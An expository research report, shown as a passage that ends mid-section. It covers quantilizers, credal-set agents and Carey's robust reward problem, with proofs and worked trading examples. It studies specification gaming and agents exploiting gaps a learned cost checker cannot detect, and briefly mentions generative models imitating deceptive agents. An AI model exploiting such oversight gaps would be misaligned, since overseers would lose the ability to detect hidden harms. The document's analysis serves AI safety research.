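# Quantilizer cost bounds: worst-case guarantees over unknown cost functions and over unknown world dynamics

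## Two things an agent can be wrong about: what is harmful and what will happen

In decision theory and AI safety research, an agent is anything that chooses among actions in pursuit of a stated objective. The objective is usually a utility function, U, which assigns a number to every possible outcome. A standard agent takes the action with the highest expected utility, the average of those numbers weighted by how probable the action makes each outcome. Quantilizers and credal-set agents choose differently because they are designed for situations in which the agent's information is faulty. Both come with a worst-case guarantee, a limit on how badly the agent can do that holds across a range of possibilities and not just for the most likely one. A quantilizer's guarantee covers a range of cost functions, which describe ways that actions might do harm the objective overlooks, while a credal-set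 agent's guarantee covers competing hypotheses about how the world responds to the agent's actions.

Throughout this report, an "action" can be a single act, a long plan or a whole policy, which is a rule for what to do in every situation that might come up. The only requirement is that the agent chooses it once.

### Harm that the objective leaves out

When Jessica Taylor, a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), introduced the quantilizer in 2015, she gave the example of an agent that is tasked with winning money on the stock market and has no regard for whether it accidentally causes a crash. The example appears in her abstract, which MIRI's *New paper* reproduces. The agent correctly finds the most profitable trades, but its utility function counts profit and leaves out the crash.

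Taylor's remedy starts from a base distribution γ, a probability distribution over actions that people have some reason to trust. One candidate MIRI describes weights actions by how likely a human is to perform them. Human traders seldom sell a billion dollars of shares in one minute, so γ gives that action very little probability without anyone having to specify that it is dangerous or why. Ordinary behaviour thus carries information about harm that the utility function lacks. MIRI warns that the method depends heavily on how γ is specified, and a γ based on reckless traders would reproduce their recklessness. A quantilizer picks at random from the best-scoring fraction q of what γ would produce, and Taylor proved that its expected cost is at most γ's expected cost divided by q, for every non-negative cost function.

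What is a cost function, then? Let w stand for an outcome, in enough detail to include whatever might be bad about it. Let h(w) be the harm in that outcome that U leaves out, a number that is zero or more. Let P(w | a) be the probability of outcome w if the agent takes action a; these probabilities are the world dynamics. The cost of an action is the harm one should expect from it:

c(a) = Σ P(w | a) h(w), summed over all outcomes w.

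Suppose only two outcomes matter to the trading agent: a calm market with harm 0 and a crash with harm 100. If selling one large block of shares causes a crash with probability 0.02, the sale has a cost of 0.02 × 100 = 2.

An estimate of the cost can be wrong because of either factor, or both. Suppose the probability of 0.02 is right, but the designers arrived at a harm of 100 by counting investors' losses and forgot the pension funds. If the right figure is 1,000, the sale costs 20. Alternatively, the harm of 100 may be right, but the trading records come from quiet years and the sale actually sets off a crash one time in five. The cost is again 20. It is also 20 if the harm is 500 and the probability is 0.04. Knowing only the value of c, nobody could tell which of these errors the designers had made.

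The two mistakes still differ, because P also enters the expected utility of an action, Σ P(w | a) U(w). An error about h doesn't affect the ranking of trades by expected profit, but an error about P can make that ranking wrong. A trader who misjudges how the market reacts to a large sale will misjudge both its profit and its danger. Errors about P also affect what one can say about the base distribution γ. A mistake about the market doesn't change how often people sell large blocks, but it can distort an estimate of the harm they do by selling, Σ γ(a) c(a), because c depends on P.

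### What a worst-case guarantee consists of

A worst-case guarantee has three parts: a set of possibilities, a quantity that stays within some limit for every possibility in the set, and an assumption that the set contains the truth. People tend to quote the limit without mentioning the set or the assumption.

Suppose the trading firm announces that a sale of this kind has an expected cost of at most 5, even in the worst case. Its analysts considered every crash probability from 0 to 0.05 but held the harm of a crash at 100. Their calculation is correct under those assumptions, but if the harm is really 1,000, the expected cost can reach 50, because they varied P and never varied h. The bound also limits only the expected cost, so if a crash happens, the harm is still the full 100 or 1,000.

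Enlarging the set makes it more credible that the truth is inside, but it also worsens the limit and sometimes removes it. If h can be any non-negative number, no finite limit holds for an action that has some chance of causing a crash. A guarantee over unknown harms therefore needs an assumption that restricts them. For a quantilizer, the assumption is that an action drawn from γ has an expected cost of at most k, the base cost. The set then contains every non-negative cost function that satisfies this bound. The guarantee doesn't require knowing which of these functions is the true one, but relying on it requires good reason to believe that the bound k holds.

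### A coin of uncertain bias

Explaining the other design requires the concept of Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) defines it as uncertainty where there are no grounds for constructing a prior, the set of probabilities that a reasoner starts with before seeing evidence. For example, suppose someone knows only that a coin's chance of heads, p, lies between 0.3 and 0.7. She has no reason to think 0.5 likelier than 0.3, and no reason to think them equally likely.

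A fair coin and a coin of unknown bias seem to call for different attitudes, even from a person who knows this little. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) presents a well-known case, due to Daniel Ellsberg, in which no single set of probabilities fits many people's preferences. An urn holds 90 marbles. Thirty are red, and the rest are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and would also rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue". The first preference requires red to be more probable than blue, and the second requires the reverse. Both preferred bets have known odds. The encyclopedia attributes another explanation to Al-Najjar and Weinstein, which is that people who are offered a bet suspect the other side has rigged it, and ordinary probabilities can model that suspicion. The case may therefore be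 better evidence of how people respond to bets offered by strangers than of how they should reason. Isaac Levi's defence of indeterminate probabilities does not rest on such experiments. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* quotes, he holds that someone can look clearly at the evidence and conclude that a definite number "would be unwarranted and arbitrary".

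Levi calls the alternative a credal set, which contains all the probability distributions that remain possible and assigns no weights to them. Aryal and colleagues also define the set as closed and convex. For the coin, it is the interval from 0.3 to 0.7. Closed means that the endpoints are included, so the worst case is itself a member of the set rather than a limit outside it. Convex means that every mixture of two members is also a member. If the coin might have a bias of 0.3 or 0.7, and someone may have chosen between two such coins by an unknown method, then every value in between is possible too. A uniform prior over the interval differs from a credal set because it assigns weights, and for the next toss it amounts to p = 0.5.

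Without weights, we can't average over the members of the set, so a bet no longer has a single expected value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses an example with two bets from the philosopher Adam Elga. Bet A loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, and bet B wins 15 on heads and loses 10 on tails. With this coin, A has an expected value of 15(1 − p) − 10p, or 15 − 25p, which is 7.5 if p is 0.3 and −2.5 if p is 0.7. The maximin rule chooses the option whose worst case over the set is best. It refuses A because refusing is worth 0 whatever p is, while A's worst case is −2.5. Someone who had settled on p = 0.5 would value A at 2.5 and take it.

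Maximin is a contested rule, and Elga's example shows one problem with deciding by credal sets. By symmetry, B also has a worst case of −2.5, so an agent that considers each bet separately refuses both, although together they pay 5 however the coin lands. Elga argued that no decision rule for credal sets could rule out refusing both, and concluded that rational belief should be precise. He later acknowledged in an erratum that certain rules do rule it out. Maximin avoids the mistake if the agent chooses its plan for both bets at once, because "accept both" has a worst case of 5. Whether maximin refuses both bets therefore depends on whether "action" means a single bet or the whole plan.

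### Who moves first

Worst-case reasoning amounts to a game in which the agent fixes its policy first, and an imaginary opponent then picks the least favourable member of the set. For example, suppose the agent must now take exactly one of the two bets. It can name one, or toss a fair coin of its own to decide between them.

| Policy | Expected value at p = 0.3 | At p = 0.5 | At p = 0.7 | Worst case |
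|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take A | 7.5 | 2.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Take B | −2.5 | 2.5 | 7.5 | −2.5 |
| Toss a fair coin to decide | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The opponent may read the policy, including that it tosses a coin, but must pick p before the agent's own coin lands. Tossing then guarantees 2.5 in expectation. If the opponent could see which bet the toss selected before picking p, the worst case would be −2.5, the same as without tossing.

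Careless statements often reverse this order. If the opponent picks p first and shows it to the agent, the agent can take A when p is low and B when p is high, and it never expects less than 2.5. The floor is the same as before, because the minimax theorem of game theory makes the two orders agree in cases like this one, but the agent has to know p to choose this way. An agent that does not know p cannot use the fact that there is a good bet for every p, so it needs one policy that is acceptable for every p.

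Unknown harms work the same way. Suppose there are ten possible actions, and we know only that their costs are non-negative and add up to at most 10. An agent that picks one uniformly at random has an expected cost of at most 1, however the opponent distributes the harm. An agent that always takes the same action could incur a cost of 10, because the opponent can assign all the harm to that action. This is why a quantilizer randomises, and why its guarantee limits the expected cost but not the cost of the particular action it draws.

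### Two guarantees, and whether they cover the same failure

Aryal and colleagues give a simple example of a credal-set guarantee. An agent faces two levers. In each round, the first pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, the second pays 1 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and otherwise they pay nothing. An unknown and possibly hostile mechanism resets the probabilities every round, so past rounds give no basis for a prior. The worst-case probabilities are 0.3 and 0.4, so the agent always pulls the second lever, even if the first has been paying better, and its expected reward is at least 0.4 per round. They concede that a uniform prior over the permitted probabilities would favour the same lever, but they object that a reasoner who uses a prior has to choose one, and a different prior would favour the first lever.

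Here the set contains every pair of chances within the two ranges, and the quantity is expected reward. The guarantee assumes that the true chances lie within those ranges. If the second lever's chance of giving a reward is sometimes only 0.1, the floor of 0.4 no longer holds. Harm can also occur while the guarantee holds. Suppose that pulling the second lever also hurts somebody in the next room, and the reward does not record it. The expected reward is still at least 0.4, because the guarantee covers only reward under uncertain dynamics and the reward leaves out this harm.

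The quantilizer's guarantee concerns harm of that unrecorded kind and sets no minimum on reward. Suppose a firm could hand its trading account to either a quantilizer or a credal-set agent, each with a valid worst-case guarantee. The guarantees don't divide neatly, with the quantilizer's covering unknown h and the credal-set agent's covering unknown P, because the cost c is made of both factors. A bound that holds for every c should cover at least some mistakes about P as well. Whether it does depends on what someone has to know about the base distribution before the bound applies.

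## Taylor's quantilizer: a bound for every non-negative cost function

The quantilizer's bound comes from comparing the probability the quantilizer gives each action with the probability the base distribution γ gives it. For example, a trading firm must choose one of four plans for the coming month. The base distribution is how often its human traders would choose each plan, and a plan's utility is the profit the firm expects from it.

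| Plan | Base probability γ | Expected utility U |
|---|---|---|
| Hold: keep the present shares | 0.5 | 1 |
| Trade: buy and sell on the news | 0.3 | 2 |
| Borrow: trade with borrowed money | 0.15 | 4 |
| Dump: sell one very large block | 0.05 | 10 |

### How a quantilizer divides its probability

We can line up the plans along a strip of length 1, from most to least profitable, giving each a length equal to its base probability. Dump covers 0 to 0.05, Borrow 0.05 to 0.2, Trade 0.2 to 0.5, and Hold the rest. A q-quantilizer picks a point uniformly at random from the first q of the strip and carries out the plan at that point. With q = 0.2, it chooses Dump with probability 0.05/0.2 = 0.25 and Borrow with probability 0.15/0.2 = 0.75, and it never chooses Trade or Hold.

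The exact definition needs a rule for actions that straddle the cut. For an action a, let B(a) be the total base probability of all actions with strictly higher expected utility, and let T(a) be the total base probability of all actions with the same expected utility as a, including a itself. The quantilizer's probability for a is then:

- γ(a)/q if B(a) + T(a) ≤ q, so that a and everything tied with it fit inside the top fraction;
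- 0 if B(a) ≥ q, so that better actions already fill the top fraction;
- [γ(a)/T(a)] × [q − B(a)]/q otherwise.

The last line applies to Borrow when q = 0.1. Dump takes up half of the top fraction, and Borrow's stretch of the strip is longer than the half that remains. Only part of Borrow's stretch fits, so Borrow gets the other half of the probability. If Borrow were two equally profitable plans with base probabilities of 0.1 and 0.05, they would split that half two to one.

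Taylor's 2015 definition handles ties this way. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, instead follows Taylor's 2016 paper and orders tied actions arbitrarily. The choice affects neither the expected utility nor the bound.

At q = 1 the quantilizer imitates the base distribution. As q shrinks towards 0 it turns into a maximiser, though Carey points out that it takes the best action only among those to which γ gives some probability. In the example, the quantilizer is certain to choose Dump whenever q is 0.05 or less.

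A planner wouldn't gain anything by filling the top of the ranking with a thousand slight variants of Dump, because the variants count by their total length on the strip, not by how many there are. If human traders have a 5% chance of choosing some variant of Dump, all the variants together still cover a length of 0.05.

### The bound and its proof

A quantilizer assigns probability at most γ(a)/q to every action a. This follows directly from the first two cases of the definition. In the third, the actions tied with a don't all fit, so q − B(a) is less than T(a), and a gets probability less than γ(a)/q. The probability ratio of a quantilizer is therefore at most 1/q for every action.

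Now take any cost function c that is never negative. Write P(a) for the quantilizer's probability of a. Multiplying P(a) ≤ γ(a)/q by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

Σ P(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ γ(a) c(a).

The left side is the quantilizer's expected cost, and the sum on the right is the expected cost under the base distribution γ. If the base distribution's expected cost is at most k, the quantilizer's is at most k/q. In MIRI's examples, a 0.1-quantilizer has at most 10 times the expected cost of γ, and a 0.01-quantilizer has at most 100 times. The proof requires c(a) ≥ 0 because multiplying by a negative number would reverse the inequality. Carey's work on hidden effects that may be good as well as bad starts from this restriction.

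This argument uses neither U nor the world dynamics. If the firm's analysts have the profits exactly backwards, the quantilizer draws from what are really the worst plans, but its probability ratio is still at most 1/q. The base cost, however, does depend on the world dynamics. In the earlier example, selling a large block had a cost of 2, or 20 if a crash was really ten times as likely as the analysts thought. If Dump has that cost and the other plans have none, the mistake raises the base cost from 0.05 × 2 = 0.1 to 1, and the 0.2-quantilizer's expected cost from 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 to 5. The quantilizer's expected cost is five times the traders' in both cases, as the theorem allows, but a firm that had relied on k = 0.1 would suffer ten times the harm it had planned for.

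### Why nobody has to list the harms

The theorem can cover infinitely many cost functions, including ones that describe harms nobody has thought of, because expected cost is a weighted sum. To find the worst cost function with a base cost of at most k, we only need to check those that put all the harm on a single action a. That action then has a cost of k/γ(a), the largest it can have without the base cost exceeding k.

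With k = 0.5 in the trading example, there are only four of these functions to check. Each puts all the cost on one plan, either 1 on Hold, 1.67 on Trade, 3.33 on Borrow or 10 on Dump. The 0.2-quantilizer never chooses Hold or Trade, so its expected cost is 0 under the first two functions. Its expected cost is 0.75 × 3.33 = 2.5 if the cost is on Borrow and 0.25 × 10 = 2.5 if it is on Dump, and both equal k/q. Spreading the cost over several plans gives a weighted average of these four results, so the expected cost can't exceed 2.5.

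The cost function can also be a yes-or-no label. Let c be 1 for actions that would end in some particular disaster and 0 for the rest, so that expected cost is the probability of choosing a disastrous action. If these actions have a total probability of one in a million under the base distribution γ, a 0.01-quantilizer chooses one with probability at most one in ten thousand. This bound holds even if nobody knows which actions have the label. MIRI gives the example of a system for curing cancer that could lower the cancer rate by raising the rate of some other fatal illness. The designers may never have imagined this plan, but if people would almost never carry it out, it has a low probability under γ, and the quantilizer raises that probability by a factor of at most 1/q.

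The same reasoning answers an objection to satisficing, an older idea in which an agent settles for any action that meets some threshold. Building a maximiser and handing it the task could easily meet the threshold, so a satisficer might do that. MIRI notes that maximising can be a good way to satisfice without being a good way to quantilize. If the base distribution gives a tiny probability to handing the task to a maximiser, the quantilizer will rarely do it.

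This protection depends on the base distribution γ being spread over reasonable behaviour at the right level of detail. A plan can look ordinary in outline and still contain an unusual step, so the probability that matters is that of the whole plan, including that step. If γ described plans only in outline, it would leave the unusual step to some other part of the system.

### Why no other agent does better under the same limit

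Suppose an agent, not necessarily a quantilizer, satisfies the same bound, so that its expected cost is at most 1/q times that of γ for every non-negative cost function. Then it can't take any action with more than 1/q times the probability that γ assigns to it. Taylor proves this by contradiction. Suppose the agent takes some action a* with probability P(a*) greater than γ(a*)/q, and let the cost function be 1/γ(a*) for a* and 0 for every other action. Then γ's expected cost is 1, while the agent's is P(a*)/γ(a*), which is more than 1/q and so violates the bound.

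If γ(a*) is 0, this cost function is undefined, but a simpler one works, which assigns a cost of 1 to a* and 0 to every other action. The expected cost is then zero under the base distribution and positive for the agent, so no multiple of the base cost can bound the agent's cost. Carey concludes that an agent with any chance of taking an action outside the base distribution can suffer an unlimited loss, since that action's cost can be arbitrarily large.

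Hence an agent keeps the promise about all cost functions exactly when it gives each action a probability of at most γ(a)/q. Among such agents, expected utility is highest for one that fills the best action to its cap, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities sum to 1. Any other agent would leave some action below its cap while giving a worse action some probability, and moving probability from the worse action to the better one would raise expected utility. A q-quantilizer fills actions in this order, so no agent that keeps the promise has a higher expected utility.

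One common suggestion for improving the quantilizer is to drop the randomness and always choose, say, the action at the 95th percentile. With a thousand equally likely actions, this raises one action's probability from 0.001 to 1, a ratio of 1,000, which is as bad as a maximiser's. Carey notes that when actions form a continuum, each action has a base probability of zero, so any agent that settles on one action has no lower limit on its performance.

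The other suggestion, to skip the highest-scoring actions because they are the most likely to exploit a mistake in the utility function, is worse under Taylor's assumptions. Sampling from the 80th to the 90th percentile has the same probability ratio as sampling from the top tenth, but a lower expected utility. Suppose the firm never dumps shares, and chooses Borrow with probability 0.75 and Trade with probability 0.25. Its expected profit is 3.5. The worst cost function puts all the harm on Borrow, for an expected cost of 2.5, which leaves a net expected profit of 1.0. The 0.2-quantilizer has the same worst expected cost but an expected profit of 5.5, which leaves 3.0.

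If the firm had evidence that the hidden harm was concentrated on Dump, skipping it would be sensible, because a profit of 3.5 with no hidden cost is better than 3.0. I think many people who find the suggestion attractive have such evidence in mind, if only informally.

 Taylor's set of cost functions contains no such information, and the quantilizer is the best choice only for someone who has none.

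### The same agent as the answer to a worst-case problem

So far we have taken q as given, but in January 2016 Taylor described the problem in a way that also determines q. She began with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure that usually tracks a goal tends to stop tracking it once someone pushes the measure to extremes. In her example, a paperclip factory's output is normally a fair guide to how useful the factory is to its owner, but a factory that makes an extreme number of paperclips is probably bad for the owner.

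Let V be the true utility, which nobody knows, and treat U as an estimate of it. Assume that the estimate is good on ordinary actions: the average size of the error |U(a) − V(a)|, weighted by γ, is at most k. An agent chooses its probabilities P, and an opponent then chooses the worst V that this assumption permits. The opponent never makes V higher than U for any action, since this would use up some of the permitted error and only help the agent. So V = U − c for some non-negative c with a base cost of at most k, and the agent's problem is to

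choose P to maximise the minimum over c of Σ P(a) [U(a) − c(a)].

The minimum has a simple form. Let R be the agent's largest probability ratio. Its expected cost is Σ [P(a)/γ(a)] γ(a) c(a), which is at most R times the base cost and so at most Rk. The opponent can reach Rk by putting all the harm on an action whose ratio is R. The value that the agent can guarantee is therefore

(expected utility) − k × (largest probability ratio).

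For any fixed R, the agent with the highest expected utility is the quantilizer with q = 1/R. The best agent overall is therefore a quantilizer, and we only need to find q. Carey proves the same result in a slightly more general setting and credits it to Taylor. The figures for the four trading plans with k = 0.5 are as follows.

| Agent | Expected utility | Largest ratio | Worst expected cost | Guaranteed value | Where the worst cost function puts the harm |
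|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| q = 1 (imitation) | 2.2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.7 | Anywhere |
| q = 0.5 | 3.4 | 2 | 1.0 | 2.4 | Any mix of Trade, Borrow and Dump |
| q = 0.2 | 5.5 | 5 | 2.5 | 3.0 | Any mix of Borrow and Dump |
| q = 0.1 | 7.0 | 10 | 5.0 | 2.0 | Dump only |
| Maximiser | 10.0 | 20 | 10.0 | 0 | Dump only |

In each row, the harm accounts for the whole base cost of 0.5. A cost of 10 on Dump and zero elsewhere is a worst case for all five agents, though any other choice would be just as bad for the imitator.

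The table compares only five agents, but 3.0 is the best that any agent can guarantee. If the opponent gives Borrow a cost of 1 and Dump a cost of 7, the base cost is 0.15 × 1 + 0.05 × 7 = 0.5, which the assumption permits. The true values of the four plans are then 1, 2, 3 and 3, so no way of choosing among them has an expected value above 3. The same reasoning gives the best q in general. The best guaranteed value is the threshold c at which the excess of utility over c, counted as zero for actions below c, has an average of k under γ. The best q is the base probability of the actions with utility above c, here 0.05 + 0.15 = 0.2.

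Taylor also lets the agent do nothing, which she values at 0. The agent acts with probability α and otherwise does nothing, so its guaranteed value is α times the value in the table. This is highest at α = 1 if that value is positive and at α = 0 if it is negative. With k = 0.5, the firm should act. With k = 3, even imitating its own traders guarantees only 2.2 − 3 = −0.8, so the firm should do nothing.

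Doing nothing is a special case here because the opponent can't attach a hidden cost to it. This assumption is reasonable for a firm that can close its trading desk for a month, but less so for a system that runs a hospital's ventilators.

### What the user has to supply

The factor 1/q is proved, but the base cost k is an assumption about the world, and the choice of agent depends heavily on k. In the trading example, the agent that always chooses Dump has the best guarantee if k is below 0.3. With k = 0.1, its guaranteed value is 10 − 20 × 0.1 = 8. The best q is 0.2 for k between 0.3 and 0.7, and 0.5 for k between 0.7 and 1.2. The firm should imitate its traders if k is between 1.2 and 2.2, and stop trading if k is higher.

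So the solution to the worst-case problem isn't always mild. If a firm believes its traders do almost no hidden harm, 0.1 on average, the solution is a maximiser, and if the real average is 0.5, the firm's guaranteed value drops from 8 to 0. If the firm had fixed q = 0.2 in advance, the same mistake would only have lowered its guaranteed value from 5.0 to 3.0.

A track record is the natural evidence for k, but it is weak evidence about rare disasters. Suppose traders like these have worked for 1,000 months without causing a crash. If the chance of a crash were 0.3% a month, they would still have about a one in twenty chance of this record. If a crash does harm of 1,000, the base cost could therefore be 3, which would put the limit for the 0.2-quantilizer at 15, compared with an expected profit of 5.5. The record also contains no information about how bad a crash would be. Someone has to judge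 that separately, in the same units as the utility, so that k can be subtracted from expected profit.

The theorem also fails to limit the probability of disaster if q is smaller than the dangerous share of the base distribution. Suppose 2% of the actions γ produces would be disastrous and all of them score well. A 0.01-quantilizer could then choose a disastrous action every time. The theorem still holds, but its upper bound on the probability of disaster is 100 times 2%, or 200%.

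Even ordinary behaviour may have a high base cost. MIRI reports that quantilizers do badly where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. In 2015, Taylor raised the possibility that small everyday actions set off long chains of very good and very bad consequences, which a superintelligent system could predict but people can't. For people, the good and bad consequences roughly cancel out. A cost function that counts only the harm leaves out the offsetting benefit, so k is large, and a quantilizer might keep most of the harm while losing that benefit.

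Using a more capable source for the base distribution can also raise k. In *Quantilizers and Generative Models* (2022), Adam Jermyn considers taking γ from a generative model, a system trained to produce more examples like those it has seen. He identifies two ways to lose safety. Lowering q selects less likely actions and weakens the bound k/q. Using a model that imitates more powerful agents raises k, because the model produces riskier actions to begin with and may sometimes imitate a deceptive agent.

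Jermyn also doubts that using a small q is worthwhile. Each halving of q adds one bit of selection and doubles the limit on expected cost, so ten bits of selection mean q = 1/1,024 and a limit of about a thousand times the base cost. He concludes that people who want more capable systems would probably do better to train bigger models for longer. This judgement about competitiveness doesn't affect the theorem, but it suggests that developers would feel pressure to change γ, and the theorem offers no protection against the effects of that change.

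### Only the costs that a machine can learn

For a moderate q, a quantilizer is easy to approximate if the agent can sample from γ. The agent draws many actions, estimates the utility threshold for the top q fraction, then keeps drawing until an action meets it. This last step takes about 1/q draws on average, or a hundred when q = 0.01. When q is one in a billion, it takes about a billion draws, which is infeasible, so the agent would have to search for good actions directly. *Quantilization*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a design one could build.

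A commenter on Taylor's 2015 account pressed this point. They saw no practical algorithm for the general problem and no obvious way to train a system to solve it, because nobody can compute the worst case over all cost functions during training. The commenter proposed taking the worst case only over cost functions that are efficient to compute and that a machine can learn. One could then train two systems together, an agent that seeks utility and an opponent that looks for a cost function on which the agent does much worse than γ. The commenter thought this was close to ordinary apprenticeship learning, in which a system learns a task from demonstrations.

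Taylor replied that sampling would work if q was not too low, and she suggested a game for lower values of q. One system produces actions, and another sees an action and bets, at fixed odds, on whether it came from the agent or from the base distribution. She thought this would work without learning a cost function. The commenter answered that this was the same idea and that the worst case would again cover only the learnable functions.

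Suppose the bettor chooses a stake c(a) ≥ 0 for each action, winning c(a) if the action came from the agent and losing c(a)/q if it came from the base distribution γ. Over equally many actions from each source, the bettor profits on average exactly when the agent's expected c is more than 1/q times that of γ. The stakes are a cost function, so an average profit means the agent violates the quantilizer's bound. A perfect bettor would find every violation, but a real one finds only those it can learn.

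The restricted version is trainable, and it also appears to let the agent guarantee more. Suppose the opponent in the trading example can't learn to tell Borrow from Dump, perhaps because both look like large orders. Any cost function it considers must then give them the same cost, which can be at most 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 with k = 0.5. An agent that always chooses Dump appears to guarantee 10 − 2.5 = 7.5, compared with 3.0 for the best quantilizer. But if Dump causes all the harm, its cost can be 10, which would reduce the agent's true value to 0, while the 0.2-quantilizer would still get 3.0.

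How much this matters depends on whether the agent can make distinctions that the opponent can't. In the example, the agent knows that Dump is more profitable than Borrow, so its search for profit leads it to the difference the opponent misses. If the opponent learns at least as well as the agent searches, there should be fewer such gaps. But a harm can still depend on a detail that no efficient learner would pick up from examples, such as whether an order number is also the password to another machine. Taylor's original bound covers that harm too, provided the base cost includes it.

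## Carey's robust reward problem: when hidden effects may be good as well as bad

A stated objective can overlook good effects as well as bad ones. Suppose some of a firm's traders warn the risk desk before they place a large order. The warning prevents accidents, but the utility function assigns it no value because it earns no profit. Taylor's cost functions count only harm, so they cannot represent this benefit. Carey's framework, the robust reward problem, allows for both kinds of effect. The quantilizer's guarantee holds in this framework only if the hidden benefits are bounded.

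### What the agent knows about the hidden effects

In this framework, the true performance of an action is U(a) + I(a). U is the explicit reward, which the designers wrote down and which plays the part of expected utility. I is the implicit reward, everything the designers care about that U leaves out, and it may be positive or negative. The agent knows U and the base distribution γ, which Carey takes from human demonstrations. It doesn't know I, except that I belongs to some set of possible functions and satisfies

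Σ γ(a) I(a) ≥ −k.

Carey calls demonstrations that meet this condition k-adequate. The idea is that a good teacher may leave something out of the instructions only if they demonstrate it. For example, a driving instructor who never mentions the mirrors should at least check them on every drive.

The condition limits the average net effect of ordinary behaviour, so a benefit from one action can offset a harm from another. Taylor's base cost limits only the average harm. If hidden effects are never good, the cost of an action is −I(a), and the two conditions are the same.

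As before, the agent chooses its probabilities P first, and an opponent then picks the worst I that the set and the condition permit. The agent's problem is to

choose P to maximise the minimum over I of Σ P(a) [U(a) + I(a)].

### A limit on hidden benefits

Suppose that no action has a hidden benefit greater than b (Carey's letter for it is c), while hidden harms can be of any size. Taylor's original problem is the case b = 0. For larger b, we can measure how far each action falls short of the greatest possible benefit, c(a) = b − I(a). This is never negative, so Taylor's bound applies to it:

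- The base distribution's expected cost is b − Σ γ(a) I(a), which is at most b + k.
- The quantilizer's expected cost is therefore at most (b + k)/q.
- Its expected hidden effect is b minus its expected cost, so it is at least b − (b + k)/q = −k/q − b(1 − q)/q.

Adding the explicit reward gives the guarantee:

(expected U) − k/q − b(1 − q)/q.

Carey also proves that no agent whose largest probability ratio is 1/q can guarantee more than this, so the best agent is still a quantilizer for some q.

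The guarantee gets worse when actions might be better than they look, because k limits only the average hidden effect, so benefits from some actions allow greater harm from others. In the four-plan trading example, let k = 0.5 and b = 1. The opponent gives Hold, Trade and Borrow a hidden benefit of 1 each, which allows it to give Dump a hidden effect of −29. The average under γ is 0.95 − 1.45 = −0.5, as the condition permits. The 0.2-quantilizer never picks Hold or Trade. It picks Borrow three quarters of the time and Dump one quarter, so its expected hidden effect is 0.75 − 7.25 = −6.5, compared with −2.5 when b is 0.

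A larger b therefore favours a larger q. In this example, q = 0.2 is best only when b is below 0.2, and q = 0.5 is best when b is between 0.2 and 0.7. When b is above 0.7, the firm should imitate its traders. Both thresholds are small compared with the traders' average earnings of 2.2, so even modest uncounted benefits can make imitation better than quantilizing.

In other words, U may overestimate true performance by any amount but may underestimate it by at most b. The source of the error doesn't matter. Carey reports that Mishra, Abbeel and Mordatch independently arrived at quantilization in 2017 for planning with a learned model of the world. Their explicit reward is the model's predicted performance for a policy, so the hidden effect is the model's prediction error. The same variable, I, can therefore represent either a harm that the explicit reward omits or a mistake about the world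 dynamics.

### A limit on hidden harms

Now suppose that no action has a hidden harm greater than d, while hidden benefits can be of any size. Always taking the action with the highest U guarantees that action's U minus d. Imitating the base distribution guarantees its average U minus k. Carey's proof shows that no strategy can guarantee more than the larger of these two values. (The theorem as printed claims that no strategy can exceed either value, which can't be right, because whichever guarantee is larger already exceeds the other.)

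The trading example shows why a quantilizer does badly here. The 0.2-quantilizer uses only Borrow and Dump. The opponent can give both plans the full harm d, and then give Hold and Trade enough benefit to keep the base average at −0.5. The quantilizer then gets 5.5 − d. An agent that always picks Dump also suffers d, but its explicit reward is 10, so it gets 10 − d. Randomising between Borrow and Dump doesn't help the quantilizer, since the opponent no longer has to choose which of them to harm.

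The following table shows what four agents can guarantee in the trading example with k = 0.5.

| Possible hidden effects | Imitate | q = 0.5 | q = 0.2 | Always Dump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No benefits, any harm | 1.7 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 0 |
| Benefits up to 0.5, any harm | 1.7 | 1.9 | 1.0 | −9.5 |
| Benefits up to 1, any harm | 1.7 | 1.4 | −1.0 | −19 |
| Any benefit, harms up to 6 | 1.7 | −2.6 | −0.5 | 4 |
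| Any benefit, harms up to 20 | 1.7 | −16.6 | −14.5 | −10 |
| Any benefit, any harm | 1.7 | No guarantee | No guarantee | No guarantee |

Many real tasks presumably have limits on both hidden benefits and hidden harms. Carey's optimality theorems don't cover that case, and the best agent depends on the sizes of the limits. If the plans had hidden harms of at most 6 and no hidden benefits, always picking Dump would guarantee 4, more than the 0.2-quantilizer's 3.0. If the harms could reach 8, always picking Dump would guarantee only 2.

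### No limit on either side

Suppose a firm has just two plans, Buy and Sell, and its traders choose each half the time. Buy has an expected profit of 1.01 and Sell has 1.00. Unknown to the firm, Buy has a hidden effect of −M and Sell has a hidden effect of +M, where M can be any number. The average hidden effect of the traders' behaviour is 0, so the demonstrations are adequate even with k = 0. A 0.5-quantilizer ranks Buy first because its expected profit is 0.01 higher, and always picks it, so its true performance is 1.01 − M, which has no lower bound.

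Much smaller departures from γ also cause this. An agent that buys with probability 0.501 has an expected hidden effect of −0.002M, which is −2,000 if M is a million. Carey's general proof uses the same construction. Any strategy that differs from γ must take some action more often than γ does and another less often, so the opponent assigns a huge harm to the first and an offsetting benefit to the second. Only exact imitation has a guarantee, which is the average U under γ minus k. An imitator that has learned from a finite number of examples will differ slightly from γ, so strictly speaking it has no guarantee either.

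The two-plan example doesn't contradict Taylor's theorem. If we count only harm, the base cost is 0.5M and the quantilizer's expected cost is M, exactly the doubling that the theorem allows when q = 0.5. The theorem doesn't count the 0.5M of expected benefit that the traders provided and the quantilizer didn't.

### Butterfly effects

Taylor's worry about butterfly effects, the distant consequences of everyday actions, is a large-scale version of the Buy and Sell example. She had suggested defining an action's cost as the amount by which its true value falls below the value of doing nothing, or zero if it doesn't. This makes every cost non-negative, as her theorem requires, but discards every benefit.

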